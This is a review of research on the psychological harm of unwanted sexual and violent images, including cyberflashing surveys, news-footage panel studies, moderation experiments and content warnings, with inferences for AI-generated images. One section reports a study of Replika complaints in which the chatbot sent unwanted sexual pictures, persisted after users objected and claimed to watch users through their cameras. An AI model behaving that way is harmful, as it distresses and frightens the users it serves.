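Researchers can't ethically send people unwanted genital photographs, so some ask them to imagine receiving one. Durán and Rodríguez-Domínguez did this with their 347 women. Women expected to feel more depressed and angry if they scored lower on hostile sexism (open antagonism towards women), were less conservative or were less religious. So did women who thought their friends often received such pictures or were less accepting of them. Benevolent sexism, the belief that women need men's protection, made no difference.

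Vizcaíno-Cuenca and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 218 women. Each read a chat between a woman and a man and imagined being the woman. In one version, both people showed sexual interest and the man then sent a picture of his genitals. In another, only the man showed interest before he sent the picture. A control group read a chat with no sexual interest and no picture.

Average anger, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 1.6 in the control group, 7.9 when the woman had shown no interest and 6.9 when she had. Anxiety was 2.0, 6.1 and 5.7 respectively. The woman's earlier interest therefore reduced anger a little but made no statistically significant difference to anxiety or sadness. Women also rated both chats with a picture as far more unpleasant than the control chat. (One passage in the paper has this last result backwards, but the table of averages is clear.)

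This is useful evidence about consent, because it suggests that being attracted to a man doesn't make an unrequested picture from him welcome. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the picture itself, because both chats with a picture also contained a sexual advance, which the control chat did not. Some of the anger could be at the man's behaviour before he sent anything. To separate the effects of the advance and the picture, the experiment would need a version with the same advance and no picture.

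Participants' beliefs also had an effect similar to the one Durán and Rodríguez-Domínguez found. When the woman in the chat had shown interest, participants who agreed more with statements that play down online sexual violence judged the picture less harshly, and milder judgements went with less anger and anxiety. Vizcaíno-Cuenca and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the pictures harmless to these women, who may have learned to accept mistreatment. That is possible, but some women may simply mind less. An evaluator who measured severity only by reported distress would be assuming that the second explanation is right, and the experiment can't show whether it is.

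Imagined reactions may not predict real ones well. Many of the women in the 2022 study said they would block the sender or talk to someone about it. Among the 92 recipients in the later pilot, 67.4% had taken no action, 16.3% had blocked the sender and 3.3% had sought support from friends. The two studies asked different women in different ways, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the difference is a reason to treat the anger scores as measures of what women expect to feel, and perhaps think they ought to feel, when they stop to consider such a picture.

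### Fear and the sense of violation

Being disgusted by a picture is different from feeling that someone has done something to you. McGlynn and Johnson (2020), in *Cyberflashing and Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, argue that cyberflashing is a sexual intrusion similar to other forms of sexual violence. On this view, the main wrong is a man imposing himself sexually on a woman, and how explicit the picture is matters less.

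Many women describe the experience as violating or frightening, but the share depends heavily on the question. In the American checklist, 28% of women felt violated. In the UK survey, 49% of the women who had experienced cyberflashing felt less safe afterwards, compared with about one in five male victims. When the Spanish women described their feelings unprompted, only 11.8% mentioned fear, although 17.6% called the experience assaultive or humiliating. Some people asked directly about safety will report mild unease they wouldn't have volunteered, and some who answer an open question briefly will leave out real fear. The true share of women who were frightened at the time probably lies between the Spanish and British figures.

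In the British survey, 52% of women who had experienced flashing in person felt less safe, compared with 49% of those who had experienced cyberflashing. This may mean that the medium matters less than one would expect. But the question apparently recorded only whether women felt less safe, so the two groups could still differ greatly in how much less safe they felt. Some women will also have experienced both kinds of flashing.

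Durham University also reports that 26% of women restrict their online activity as a result of sexual exposure, compared with 11% of men. This restriction is a loss even for a woman with no psychological symptoms. A person who leaves a dating app or stops posting under her own name may feel well afterwards because she has given something up, and a symptom questionnaire would not measure that loss.

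The data show that a substantial minority of women, perhaps as many as half, feel violated or unsafe after receiving unwanted sexual images. How long the feeling lasts is much less clear.

### Lasting symptoms

Vizcaíno-Cuenca and colleagues write that research has shown long-term consequences of unsolicited genital images, including anxiety and depression. They cite *Investigating the Psychological Impact of Cyber-Sexual Harassment* (Iroegbu, O’Brien and colleagues, 2024), but that study can't support the claim because it questioned women only once and didn't measure the effect of receiving pictures.

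The study by Iroegbu and colleagues measured unwanted sexual attention and coercion online, which is broader than being sent sexual images. It recruited 217 women, and the main analysis covered 136. They answered 14 questions about experiences such as being asked to talk about sex or pressured to send intimate pictures of themselves. Forty-four per cent had experienced at least some of this. These women averaged 2.58 on a five-point scale of trauma symptoms, compared with 2.14 for the others, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also had more symptoms of anxiety and depression and were less satisfied with their bodies. Iroegbu and colleagues say that future research should record whether the harasser sent a sexual picture and how severe the harassment was.

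Online harassment still predicted all three outcomes after allowing for age, education, social media use and general online victimisation, though it explained only about 3 to 4% of the variation in each. When the analysis also allowed for sexual harassment in person, the estimated effect of online harassment on trauma symptoms fell from 0.43 to 0.26 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.63), and online harassment no longer significantly predicted any of the outcomes.

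This doesn't show that online harassment is harmless. Women who had experienced one kind of harassment, online or in-person, had usually experienced the other (the correlation was 0.69), and it is very hard to separate the effects of two causes that overlap so much in a sample of 136 people. In-person harassment wasn't a significant predictor of trauma symptoms or of anxiety and depression in the same analysis either. The confidence interval for online harassment includes both no effect and quite a large one. The study also has no separate figure for unwanted pictures, which are only a part of online harassment.

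In Hayman's Irish survey, which asked women directly about the effects of their experiences, 42% of the 281 women said these had harmed their mental health and 24% said they had harmed their sleep. These answers at least link the harm to the experiences, but they rely on the women's own judgement of the cause, and most of the women had experienced more than cyberflashing. For instance, 64% had received unwanted explicit comments, threats or requests by text.

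A longitudinal study would help most, measuring people's mental health before and after some of them receive unwanted pictures. No study of adults appears to have done this, and Vizcaíno-Cuenca and colleagues were still calling for longitudinal research in June 2026. Lasting symptoms from unwanted pictures are plausible for some recipients but not established, and there is no basis for estimating how common they are.

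### Sender, place and repetition

Recipients usually can't tell what a sender intends. According to Dolan (2023), in *Cyberflashing research*, people who send these pictures tend to be trying to flirt or get a picture in return. Vizcaíno-Cuenca and colleagues see the practice mainly as misogyny and point to research in which men who had sent such pictures showed more hostile attitudes towards women. Both explanations could be true, of different men or of the same man. When a woman gets a picture from a stranger, her fear depends on what she guesses his motive to be.

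The fear of escalation has some basis. The UK survey followed an inquiry into the rape and murder of Sarah Everard by a police officer whose earlier non-contact sexual offending had been ignored. McGlynn's *‘Freedom Under Threat’*, which summarises the survey, mentions the risk that such offences will escalate. One case doesn't show how often men who send pictures go on to do worse, and the surveys don't try to estimate this. Recipients can still feel unsafe without thinking escalation is likely.

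Strangers seem to send most of the pictures. In the experiment by Vizcaíno-Cuenca and colleagues, 131 of the 218 women had received an unsolicited genital image in real life, and 65.6% of these had received them only from unknown men. Images from a familiar sender may be no less upsetting. Hayman found that women targeted by a partner or ex-partner were especially likely to report difficulty trusting people (67%, against 42% of all the women). These figures cover every form of online sexual violence, so the figure for cyberflashing by an ex-partner might differ.

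The sender's physical distance probably also affects how recipients react. A man who sends a picture to a woman in the same train carriage can watch her open it and follow her off at her stop. But this is unusual, as YouGov found that two thirds of recipients had received the pictures on social media, where the sender could be anywhere. None of these surveys compares reactions to nearby and distant senders.

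Among the 131 Spanish women, 21.4% had received five or more pictures, and 40% of the Irish women had experienced repeated cyberflashing by direct message, but neither study reports whether later pictures were worse than the first. The nearest evidence is from Marcotte and her colleagues, who found that women who had received more unsolicited advances from men in the past year were more likely to choose several negative reactions. This fits the idea that previous harassment makes a picture more upsetting, but women who get more advances may also get cruder pictures, or have more pictures to base their answers on.

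Threats are associated with the worst outcomes. In the Irish survey, 80% of women who had faced sextortion, meaning a threat of harm unless they sent an intimate image, reported harm to their mental health, compared with 42% overall. Among those threatened with the release of an altered image resembling a nude of them, the figure was 91%. These women were frightened about pictures of themselves, so the figures reflect the harm of being depicted, or of facing that prospect, and shouldn't be used to score how bad it is to see an unwanted picture of someone else.

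In the Spanish pilot, 23.9% of the women said the picture came with other forms of online sexual violence. Even a perfect measure of these women's distress would reflect the whole episode, so it would overstate the distress caused by the picture alone.

### When nobody sent the picture

A user who asks an image model for a picnic scene and gets a nude has not been singled out by a stranger who might be on the same train, follow them home or expect a reply. None of the surveys or experiments above compares a picture from a person with the same picture from a machine, so how much of the harm remains when a model produces the image can only be inferred.

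When an unrequested nude comes from an image generator instead of a person, disgust should mostly remain, because it is at least partly a response to the picture itself. Moderators have intrusive thoughts about images that nobody aimed at them personally, although much of that material is far worse than a nude. Fear of the sender should mostly disappear, so the 49% of British women who felt less safe is not a good estimate of how many women would feel that way about a nude from an image generator.

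Anger and the feeling of disrespect are harder to predict. Vizcaíno-Cuenca and colleagues describe anger as a response to a demeaning offence that one can blame on somebody, and it was the strongest negative emotion in their experiment. A user might feel less anger towards a program than towards a man, or might direct it at the company. We can't tell from the American figures how much of the reaction would remain without a human sender, since a woman who ticked both "grossed out" and "disrespected" might have been reacting to the picture, the sender or both.

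The closest evidence on a non-human sender concerns Replika, a companion chatbot. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play Store reviews of the app and filtered them down to 800 complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Of these, 106 concerned unwanted photo exchanges, in which Replika sent a sexual picture or asked the user for photos. Some of the pictures arrived blurred, with an offer to reveal them for a subscription fee.

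Disgust and anger were common in the reviews, and much of the anger was directed at the company. One reviewer who received sexual pictures while asking important questions wrote "Shame on you all". Reviewers also expressed fear, often when the chatbot had acted like a person with access to them. Some wrote that it claimed to be watching them through their camera. One reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after it said it would chase them, and others were convinced that real people were typing the replies.

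The reviews can't establish Namvarpour and colleagues' conclusion that harassment by a machine does no less emotional harm than harassment by a person. The researchers kept only negative reviews, had no comparison group of people harassed by humans, and couldn't check what had happened to any reviewer. Even in the worst month, sexual harassment complaints made up less than 3% of all reviews. The reviews do show that some people report serious distress after sexual behaviour from a chatbot, and that fear doesn't always require a human sender. A system that seems to have intentions, or claims to know where the user is, may be enough to cause it.

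If so, an image generator that returns a nude should cause less fear than a companion that sends the same nude with a message about wanting the user, because the generator has no persona and makes no advances. The companion could also do damage that a stranger couldn't. Some Replika users had come to it for emotional support and felt let down when it turned sexual. In 177 of the 800 complaints, users described it persisting, often after they had objected. A score for the picture alone would be the same for both products.

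None of this applies when a person uses an image generator to make a sexual picture and sends it to someone who doesn't want it. The recipient still has a human sender to worry about, and the surveys of cyberflashing apply about as well as they do to photographs.

Researchers could test how much the sender matters by slightly changing the Spanish experiment. Participants would imagine receiving the same picture from a stranger, from someone who had typed the wrong number, from a companion chatbot or from an image generator given an innocent prompt. The wrong-number version would be especially informative because a person still sends the picture, but not to the participant on purpose. If it produced nearly as much anger and anxiety as the deliberate picture, evaluators would have reason to think that AI output can cause much of the same harm. If participants felt only mild disgust, evaluators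 should give cyberflashing research much less weight when they score an unrequested nude.

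## Population studies of violent news and social media footage

Unlike cyberflashing, violent news footage resembles AI output in that no stranger has picked out the viewer and sent it to them. But the footage usually shows a real event, and a bombing can frighten people whether or not they see pictures of it. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of the public after terrorist attacks and mass shootings, so it is hard to separate the effect of the pictures from that of the event.

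### The Boston Marathon panel

The best of these surveys are panel studies, in which researchers question the same people several times. Attacks are unpredictable, but a polling company with a standing panel may already have information about its members' health and habits. Researchers can question the members soon after an attack, then check whether those with symptoms were unwell or watched a lot of television before it.

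Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014), in *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings*, used such a panel after the April 2013 attack, which killed three people and injured more than 260. Two to four weeks later, they surveyed 4,675 adults: 846 in the Boston area, 941 in New York City and 2,888 in the rest of the country. For 72% of them, the polling company already had a record of whether a doctor had diagnosed anxiety or depression, and for 94% it had a record of their usual television habits.

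Participants estimated how many hours a day they had spent on coverage of the bombing in the week after it happened, counting television, radio, print, online news and social media. They also rated 30 symptoms of acute stress, such as feeling on edge, which gave a total score between 30 and 180. The average was 43.4, so most people were not very distressed. Only 4.5% had the combination of symptoms that the researchers classed as high acute stress.

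People who followed the coverage for longer had higher scores. Compared with those who spent less than an hour and a half a day on it, people scored 2.6 points higher if they spent one and a half to three hours, 6.4 points higher if they spent three to six hours, and 15.9 points higher if they spent six hours or more. These differences are adjusted for earlier mental health, demographics, and direct exposure to this attack and to previous disasters. The odds of high acute stress were 9.6 times as high in the group that spent six hours or more as in the group that spent the least time (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 24.4).

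Direct exposure to the bombing was associated with only 6.2 extra points, well under half the figure for six hours of coverage. In their 2024 review, Holman and colleagues describe heavy media exposure as a stronger predictor of acute stress than being at the site of the bombings. This overstates the result, because only about 53 of the roughly 449 people in the "direct exposure" group had been at or near the site. Nearly all the others were in the group because someone close to them had been there, and only about 23 people in the entire sample knew anyone who was injured. The study shows that people who followed the news very heavily reported more stress than people with a personal connection to the marathon, but it doesn't show that watching a bombing is worse than being in one.

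The people directly exposed to the attack also followed more coverage afterwards. If the attack caused them to follow more, comparing people with equal hours of coverage leaves out part of the attack's effect.

### Bloody images and the next attack

The Boston analysis counted an hour of radio the same as an hour of video, so the figures above don't measure the effect of images specifically. *Media Exposure to Collective Trauma, Mental Health, and Functioning* (2020), by the same research group, addressed this by also using participants' reports of how often they had seen graphic (bloody) pictures. According to the 2024 review, people who had seen such pictures more often had more post-traumatic stress symptoms six months later. They were also more afraid of terrorism and functioned less well in daily life. All three results held after allowing for hours of coverage.

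This is the most relevant finding in the panel research because it suggests that what people see matters, as well as how long they follow the news. But the measure is too coarse to supply a severity weight because it treats all bloody pictures alike, and the review lists which content does the most harm as an open question. People who were more upset by the bombing may also have remembered seeing more blood.

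Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress*, followed the Boston panel for three years. The last of their four surveys began five days after a gunman killed 49 people at Pulse, a nightclub in Orlando, in June 2016. They analysed the 4,165 people who had answered at least two of the surveys and found this sequence:

1. People who had followed more coverage of the Boston bombing had more post-traumatic stress symptoms six months later (a correlation of 0.33).
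2. People with more of these symptoms worried more about future disasters and violence at the two-year survey (0.44).
3. People who worried more then followed more coverage of the Pulse shooting (0.23) and had more acute stress after it (0.48).

Thompson and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which coverage causes distress and distress leads to more viewing. The link from worry to viewing is the weakest, with a correlation of 0.23, which explains only about 5% of the variation in hours. The amount of coverage people followed after Boston was a better predictor of how much they followed after Pulse (0.39), which could be simple habit. But worry still predicted viewing when the statistical model allowed for habit.

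A bigger problem is that the model left out how distressed people were in the first weeks after the Boston bombing. Someone badly shaken by the attack might have watched more news that week and still had symptoms six months later, even if the news did no harm. The group's earlier research on the attacks of 11 September 2001 is stronger on this point. It found that frequent early viewing of 9/11 television predicted post-traumatic stress symptoms two to three years later, as summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Repeated Exposure to Media Images of Traumatic Events May Be Harmful*. Holman and colleagues note that this analysis allowed for people's initial acute stress.

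### Choosing to watch a beheading

Most people in these studies had turned on the news themselves, so they had agreed to hear about an attack, though perhaps not to see every picture. Sarah Redmond, a psychologist in the same research group, studied a more deliberate choice, whether to watch the videos that the Islamic State group posted in 2014 of its members beheading American journalists. News programmes mostly refused to show the killings, but people could easily find the videos online.

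*Who views graphic media and why?* (Redmond, 2017) used the 2015 survey of the Boston panel, which had 3,341 respondents. About 20% had watched part of a beheading video and 5% had watched all of one. Men, Christians, older people, unemployed people and those who watched more television were more likely to have watched. So were people who had experienced more violence in their lives and those who had reported more fear of terrorism in a survey the year before the videos appeared. People who had been diagnosed with anxiety or depression were not significantly more or less likely to have watched.

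Redmond also asked people to explain in their own words why they had watched. Some gave more than one reason:

| Reason | Watched a whole video (139 people) | Started but stopped (350 people) |
|---|---|---|
| To get information or check that it was real | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| Curiosity | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| It was on the news | 9.4% | 37.1% |
| Unintentional, don't know, or other | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| No reason given | not reported | 22.0% |

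Accidental viewing seems to have been uncommon, but its rate can't be calculated from the table because the "unintentional" row also includes people who didn't know why they had watched. Some of those who saw a video on the news may also have been taken by surprise. People in this group saw an edited clip, not the killing itself. If the percentages hold for everyone who watched, nearly a third of the people the study counts as viewers saw only a clip of this kind. The question also asked people why they "chose" to watch, which probably made the answers less reliable as a measure of accidental viewing.

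People who had watched at least part of a video were more distressed and fearful than those who hadn't, even after Redmond allowed for their earlier distress and fear. The difference in distress was slightly larger than that between unemployed and employed people. Watching was not significantly linked to problems in daily functioning. Redmond's thesis measured distress in the same survey as viewing, but the version she and her colleagues published in 2019 measured it in a later survey. Young (2019) reports in *A new study has investigated who watched the ISIS beheading videos* that viewers were still more distressed and fearful a year after answering the questions about watching.

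In The Global Coalition's *Why do we watch Daesh beheadings?*, Redmond and Roxane Cohen Silver conclude that a single short clip was enough to raise the risk of later symptoms. The data don't support this as stated. Participants said whether they had watched "one (or more)" of the videos, so some may have seen several, and people who seek out one beheading video may well watch other violent footage.

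For involuntary exposure, the main limitation of Redmond's analysis of distress is that it compared viewers with non-viewers without separating people who sought out a video from those who came across one by accident. The 2024 review suggests that surprise may add to a viewer's distress, so accidental viewers could be worse off than people who chose to watch the same clip. However, accidental viewers may also look away sooner.

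### Footage that platforms recommend

In 2014, most people who watched a beheading video in full had made some effort to find it. Autoplay and recommendation systems have since made that effort much less necessary.

In September 2025, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, an American conservative commentator, at a university event. Bauder (2025), in *Social media trounces old media gatekeepers as news source*, reports that traditional news organisations avoided showing the moment of the shooting. Silver told Classical WMHT (2025) that people on social media "really had to be vigilant about avoiding these images". Fortune (2025) describes a young man who didn't believe the news and went to X to check it, where a video of the death that he hadn't chosen to watch started playing automatically and sickened him. A 17-year-old who came across the footage while scrolling told the same magazine that it was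 "a bit traumatizing, but I've seen worse".

Western University (2026) describes an early 2026 survey of more than 1,000 Canadians aged 13 to 18. Half had seen footage of Kirk's death, and 85% had seen some kind of real violence online. Only 7% had ever searched for violent or gory material. About a third said they mostly saw it because an app, game or website had shown or recommended it, and just under 40% because a stranger had posted it. These two answers may overlap, because a recommendation system often decides which strangers' posts a user sees.

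Nearly two thirds of the teenagers said such material left them with negative emotions. The researchers questioned them only once, so the survey can't show how long the feelings lasted or whether the footage made anyone ill. The figures on searching and recommendations cover violent material in general, so the share who saw the Kirk video by accident could be different. But the survey is good evidence that involuntary exposure to real violence is now ordinary for Canadian teenagers. It doesn't show whether this exposure harms them more than it would harm adults.

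An Instagram error in late February 2025 is the clearest example of a platform showing violence to people who hadn't asked for it. Duffy reports in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* that many users suddenly saw a stream of recommended videos of people being beaten or killed. PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025) adds that some of the videos had millions of views and that users saw gore even with Instagram's sensitive-content filter at its strictest setting. Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised and said it had fixed the error.

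It isn't clear that anyone has measured how the graphic videos that Meta's error pushed into Instagram feeds affected the people who saw them. Meta did not disclose what had gone wrong or how many users were affected, according to BOOM's *Meta Fixes Error That Pushed Graphic Videos Into Instagram Feeds*, so outsiders can't calculate a rate of exposure. View counts don't help much, because they include people who sought out the videos before the error. CBS News later found more than 600 Instagram accounts posting real violence between February and April 2025, some of it with millions of views, so people could also come across such footage without the error.

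If the error affected some users and not others for technical reasons unrelated to their fears or tastes, Meta could have surveyed both groups a week later and again after a few months. Comparing them would have avoided the main weakness of the panel studies, that people largely choose how much to watch.

### Whether the footage causes the distress

Redmond's results suggest that anxious people watch more violent news. Each additional point on her scale of earlier fear raised the odds of having watched a beheading video by about 12%. Holman and colleagues think it most plausible that the influence runs both ways, with distressed people following the news to cope and the news then prolonging their distress.

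The study's main safeguard was to adjust for earlier diagnoses of anxiety and depression. Those diagnoses were almost unrelated to how much coverage people followed (a correlation of 0.03), so adjusting for them can't remove much bias. The polling company had not recorded fear of terrorism before the bombing, and that fear does seem to affect viewing. Some of the 15.9-point difference could therefore reflect how frightened people already were.

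The reported hours are also doubtful. Participants estimated them two to four weeks later, and the researchers added together their answers for each kind of media. According to Thompson and colleagues, the totals for the Boston bombing ran as high as 33 hours a day. Some people were presumably using two or three sources at once, but others must have been guessing. *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms* (2021), a survey of the French population after the Paris attacks of November 2015, warns that people can overstate or understate their media use. Random errors would make the link with stress look weaker than it is, but if upset people exaggerate their viewing, the link would look stronger.

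Separating the images from the event is even harder. The Boston questionnaire covered symptoms since "the Boston Marathon bombings and their aftermath", so a woman on edge because she expected another bomb would score the same as one who kept picturing a severed leg. People with more reason to feel threatened seem to react more strongly. In the Boston study, those with direct exposure to 9/11 scored 4.9 points higher than others. After the Pulse shooting, which took place at a gay club on its Latin night, LGBTQ+ and Hispanic Americans reported more acute stress. According to the 2024 review, greater media exposure explained only part of this difference.

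More coverage is sometimes associated with less distress. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* (2019) compared periods with more and less media coverage of the marathon, much of it positive in tone. In periods with more coverage, people reported less distress about the bombing (*d* = 0.44) and startled less strongly in response to threat (*d* = 0.64). The study was small, and only the startle result remained significant after correction for testing several outcomes. Still, the findings are a good reason not to treat hours of coverage as a measure of harm, since an hour about runners returning to the course is unlike an hour of footage of the blast.

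Repeated viewing of real violence probably worsens some people's distress. The finding on bloody images, the long follow-up after 9/11, and the association between daily exposure and distress among content moderators all suggest this. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the panel studies provide almost no evidence about a single clip that someone didn't choose to see.

### Fictional and generated violence

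When a user asks an image generator for a picture of a road and gets a crushed body, no crash has happened and no attacker is at large. If the user knows the image is generated, distress from fear of the event should mostly be absent. An evaluator who took a severity weight from the Boston results would count some of that fear as harm from the picture. The exposure is also much shorter. A user might close an unwanted image within two seconds, whereas six hours of coverage a day for a week is 42 hours.

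Disgust and intrusive memories may depend less on whether the event was real. The panel surveys can't settle this because they all concern real attacks, and most experiments on media violence have used video games, whose players know the events aren't real. Holman and colleagues list as an open question whether people respond the same way to real and AI-generated images.

Whether the viewer believes an image is real may matter more than how it was made. A person who typed a prompt knows the picture is generated. Someone who sees a generated video of a bombing in a social media feed may take it for news, worry about relatives in that city and look for more footage, just as they would after a real attack. Learning the next day that the bombing never happened should end that worry, but they might still have intrusive memories of the video.

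## Laboratory experiments on disturbing images

The surveys of news audiences leave it unclear whether distressed people simply watch more, and whether the event upset them more than the pictures did. Experimenters can rule out the first possibility by deciding who sees what, and make the second less likely by showing events that pose no threat to the viewer. But they have to work with willing volunteers and fairly mild material.

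### The trauma film paradigm

Psychologists have a standard method for producing intrusive memories on purpose, the trauma film paradigm. It usually goes as follows.

1. Healthy volunteers watch a distressing film. In *Comparing a new visuospatial intervention administered 3 days after a trauma film*, the film lasted just under 15 minutes and had 16 scenes, including car accidents, violence and surgery. Volunteers sat in a dark room close to a laptop and tried to imagine themselves as bystanders.
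2. For about a week, they keep a diary with a section for each morning, afternoon and evening. They make a mark whenever part of the film comes to mind unexpectedly, and leave out anything they recalled on purpose.
3. They write a few words about each memory. *Intrusive Memories and Voluntary Memory of a Trauma Film* gives the example of "an image of the eye operation".
4. The researchers check that each memory comes from the film and add up the total.

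The written descriptions link each intrusive memory to its cause, which a survey of general symptoms does not do. Someone who describes intrusive memories of the eye operation in a film must have watched that film.

Most volunteers have a few intrusive memories after the experiment. *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* gives an average of five or six in the following week, across 16 studies with 458 people. In *Effects of doxycycline on intrusive experimental trauma memory*, a drug trial, volunteers recorded an average of 3.47 over eight days. About 9% recorded none, and one recorded 21.

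The memories also became fewer, less vivid and less distressing over the week of the drug trial. In the trial's statistical model, their number falls by about 29% with each time step. If a step is one day, the number would halve about every two days. An unwanted picture from an image generator is much less exposure than 15 minutes of film that the viewer has promised to watch closely, so most users would probably have fewer memories of it.

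With random assignment, chance decides who gets which version of an experiment. Anxious people are then about equally likely to end up in each group, so if one group does clearly worse, the version they got is the likely reason. But this only shows the effect of what differs between the groups. In the drug trial, everyone watched the film and chance decided who got the drug and who got a placebo, so comparing the groups measures the drug's effect, not the film's.

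### Blurred pictures and imaginary glass

Facebook lets its moderators blur disturbing images or remove the colour. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. In an online experiment, 309 American adults acted as moderators and judged whether each of 32 pictures broke a set of rules. Twenty-four of the pictures were unpleasant, including images of dead bodies, torture and animal abuse. Participants were randomly assigned to see the originals (103 people), greyscale versions (104) or blurred versions (102). They rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task, then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the pictures came to mind.

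The three groups had similar increases in anxiety and negative mood and similar decreases in positive mood. Picture format explained almost none of the variation in these changes and about 1% of the variation in the number of intrusive memories. The blurred group reported 1.42 times as many intrusive memories as the group that saw the originals, but the 95% confidence interval (0.94 to 2.12) includes 1, the value for no difference.

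Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people imagine the missing details, and the group shown blurred pictures did report putting a lot of effort into this. A simpler explanation is that the blur didn't hide much. It had to be light enough for people to do the task, and participants with blurred pictures still recognised an average of 13.45 of the 14 clearest violations, compared with 13.56 for those with the originals. The experiment is good evidence that a light blur doesn't help much, but it didn't test a blur heavy enough to make a body unrecognisable.

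In a second experiment, Lewitzka and colleagues let 365 people choose between original, greyscale and blurred images. Seventy per cent chose the originals, most often because they wanted to judge accurately. The 110 who chose greyscale or blur had almost the same rise in anxiety as the others (*d* = −0.03) and almost as many intrusive memories (8.80 against 9.16). Their negative mood rose slightly less (*d* = −0.18, not statistically significant), but they found these memories more distressing (*d* = 0.31).

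The people who chose a milder format were probably more sensitive to begin with. If so, similar anxiety in the two groups could mean that the format helped, though there was no sign of this in the randomised experiment. Most people who chose greyscale believed it had reduced the pictures' impact.

McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, used a similar task to test advice, found in guides for journalists, to picture bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. They randomly assigned 100 people to picture the glass during the task and 102 to do the task without it. The first group described where their glass would stand, and the researchers reminded them of it three times.

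| Outcome | With imaginary glass | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (6 to 24), before and after | 9.4 to 14.2 | 9.1 to 14.3 |
| Negative mood (10 to 50), before and after | 12.6 to 17.7 | 12.1 to 17.5 |
| Positive mood (10 to 50), before and after | 30.5 to 24.1 | 30.1 to 24.6 |
| Intrusive memories in five minutes | 9.4 | 9.9 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, and the one for intrusive memories was tiny (*d* = 0.03). The paper's title is still a little too strong, because people who imagined the glass rated their memories as less vivid (*d* = 0.55), less unwanted (*d* = 0.49) and less intrusive (*d* = 0.39). The memories were also somewhat less distressing (*d* = 0.30), but this result fell just short of significance.

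These ratings are weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment because only people who reported at least one memory gave them. Based on the published figures, that was about 80 of the 100 people with the glass and 68 of the 102 without. If the instruction led some people to notice and report faint memories, the average memory would look milder without anyone being better off. The glass may have made some memories milder, but the case for recommending it is weak.

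The result doesn't count against mental distancing in general. McDonough and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which various kinds of distancing had a medium-sized effect on emotion, and their own participants didn't feel any further from the pictures when they imagined the glass. Someone sitting at a computer may already feel about as far away as imaginary glass could make them.

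Forty of the 100 people said the glass had helped. Their anxiety rose by 6.2 points, compared with 3.7 among the other 60. As with the greyscale pictures, the more sensitive people may have been keener to believe that they were protected. An AI company that asked users whether a safety feature had made them feel better could easily get a favourable answer even if the feature did nothing.

The key-press counts of nine or ten intrusive memories in five minutes also shouldn't be compared with the diary counts of five or six in a week. Participants in the key-press task were watching for memories minutes after seeing the pictures, and McDonough and colleagues acknowledge that telling people to do this may produce some of the memories. The key-press counts are useful for comparing groups within an experiment, but not for estimating how often an ordinary user would remember an image.

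### Content warnings

Warnings are the most thoroughly tested protection. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined 12 studies of notices that upcoming material might bring back bad experiences. In an article for Heterodox Academy, an association of academics, they say that the studies had over 7,000 participants in total and that nearly all the results came from samples that included trauma survivors.

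The effect sizes in the table come from a 2022 preprint of the analysis, as reported in Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, and may differ slightly from those in the final paper. The numbers of studies come from *Caution*, an Association for Psychological Science article.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (*d*) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress after seeing the material | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
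| Anxiety before seeing it | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |

The result for distress is the firmest of the three, with an interval narrow enough to rule out any sizeable benefit from warnings for the average participant. The interval for anticipatory anxiety is wide, so warnings could make people slightly or much more nervous. Bridgland and colleagues call the findings on avoidance mixed, because warnings sometimes made people more likely to look.

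The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a review by three suicide prevention researchers, notes that the studies mostly measured immediate reactions in Western adults. The reviewers add that many young people have told them warnings are helpful. The young people's view deserves some weight, although the experiments on blur and imaginary glass show that people can easily misjudge what protects them.

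Later experiments tested the screens that Instagram uses to blur sensitive pictures and warn viewers about them. In one of the three studies in *A nervous wait* (2023), 203 people looked through a mock Instagram feed. About half saw 20 warning screens with no way to uncover the pictures, and the rest saw plain grey squares in the same places. Anxiety rose in the group with warnings (*d* = 0.39) and hardly changed in the other (*d* = 0.02), though neither group saw anything unpleasant.

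This anxiety is a real but modest harm. Among people who believed the warnings covered negative pictures, it came to about 1.3 points on the scale McDonough and colleagues used, while disturbing pictures themselves raised anxiety by about five points. The harm would matter most for an AI system that put warnings on many harmless images.

Warnings may work better if they also tell people how to cope with the image. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions* (2025) reports two experiments in which the screens also told people how to distract themselves or, in one experiment, how to think about the picture differently. Participants who got these instructions reported less distress than those who got none. The second experiment assigned the instructions at random, which makes the result more convincing.

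### Whether a warning makes exposure voluntary

A warning might still matter if it made the exposure voluntary, which depends on what the viewer can do next. In another of the studies in *A nervous wait*, the warning appeared for five seconds and then the unpleasant picture appeared automatically. Viewers knew that something bad was coming but could avoid it only by looking away or leaving the study, so the warning did almost nothing to make the exposure voluntary.

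Most people who can decline to view disturbing material look anyway. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (2022), 80 to 85% of participants said they would uncover a screened picture or did so. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a seven-day diary of the warnings they saw online. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning viewed the material, mostly out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid the material.

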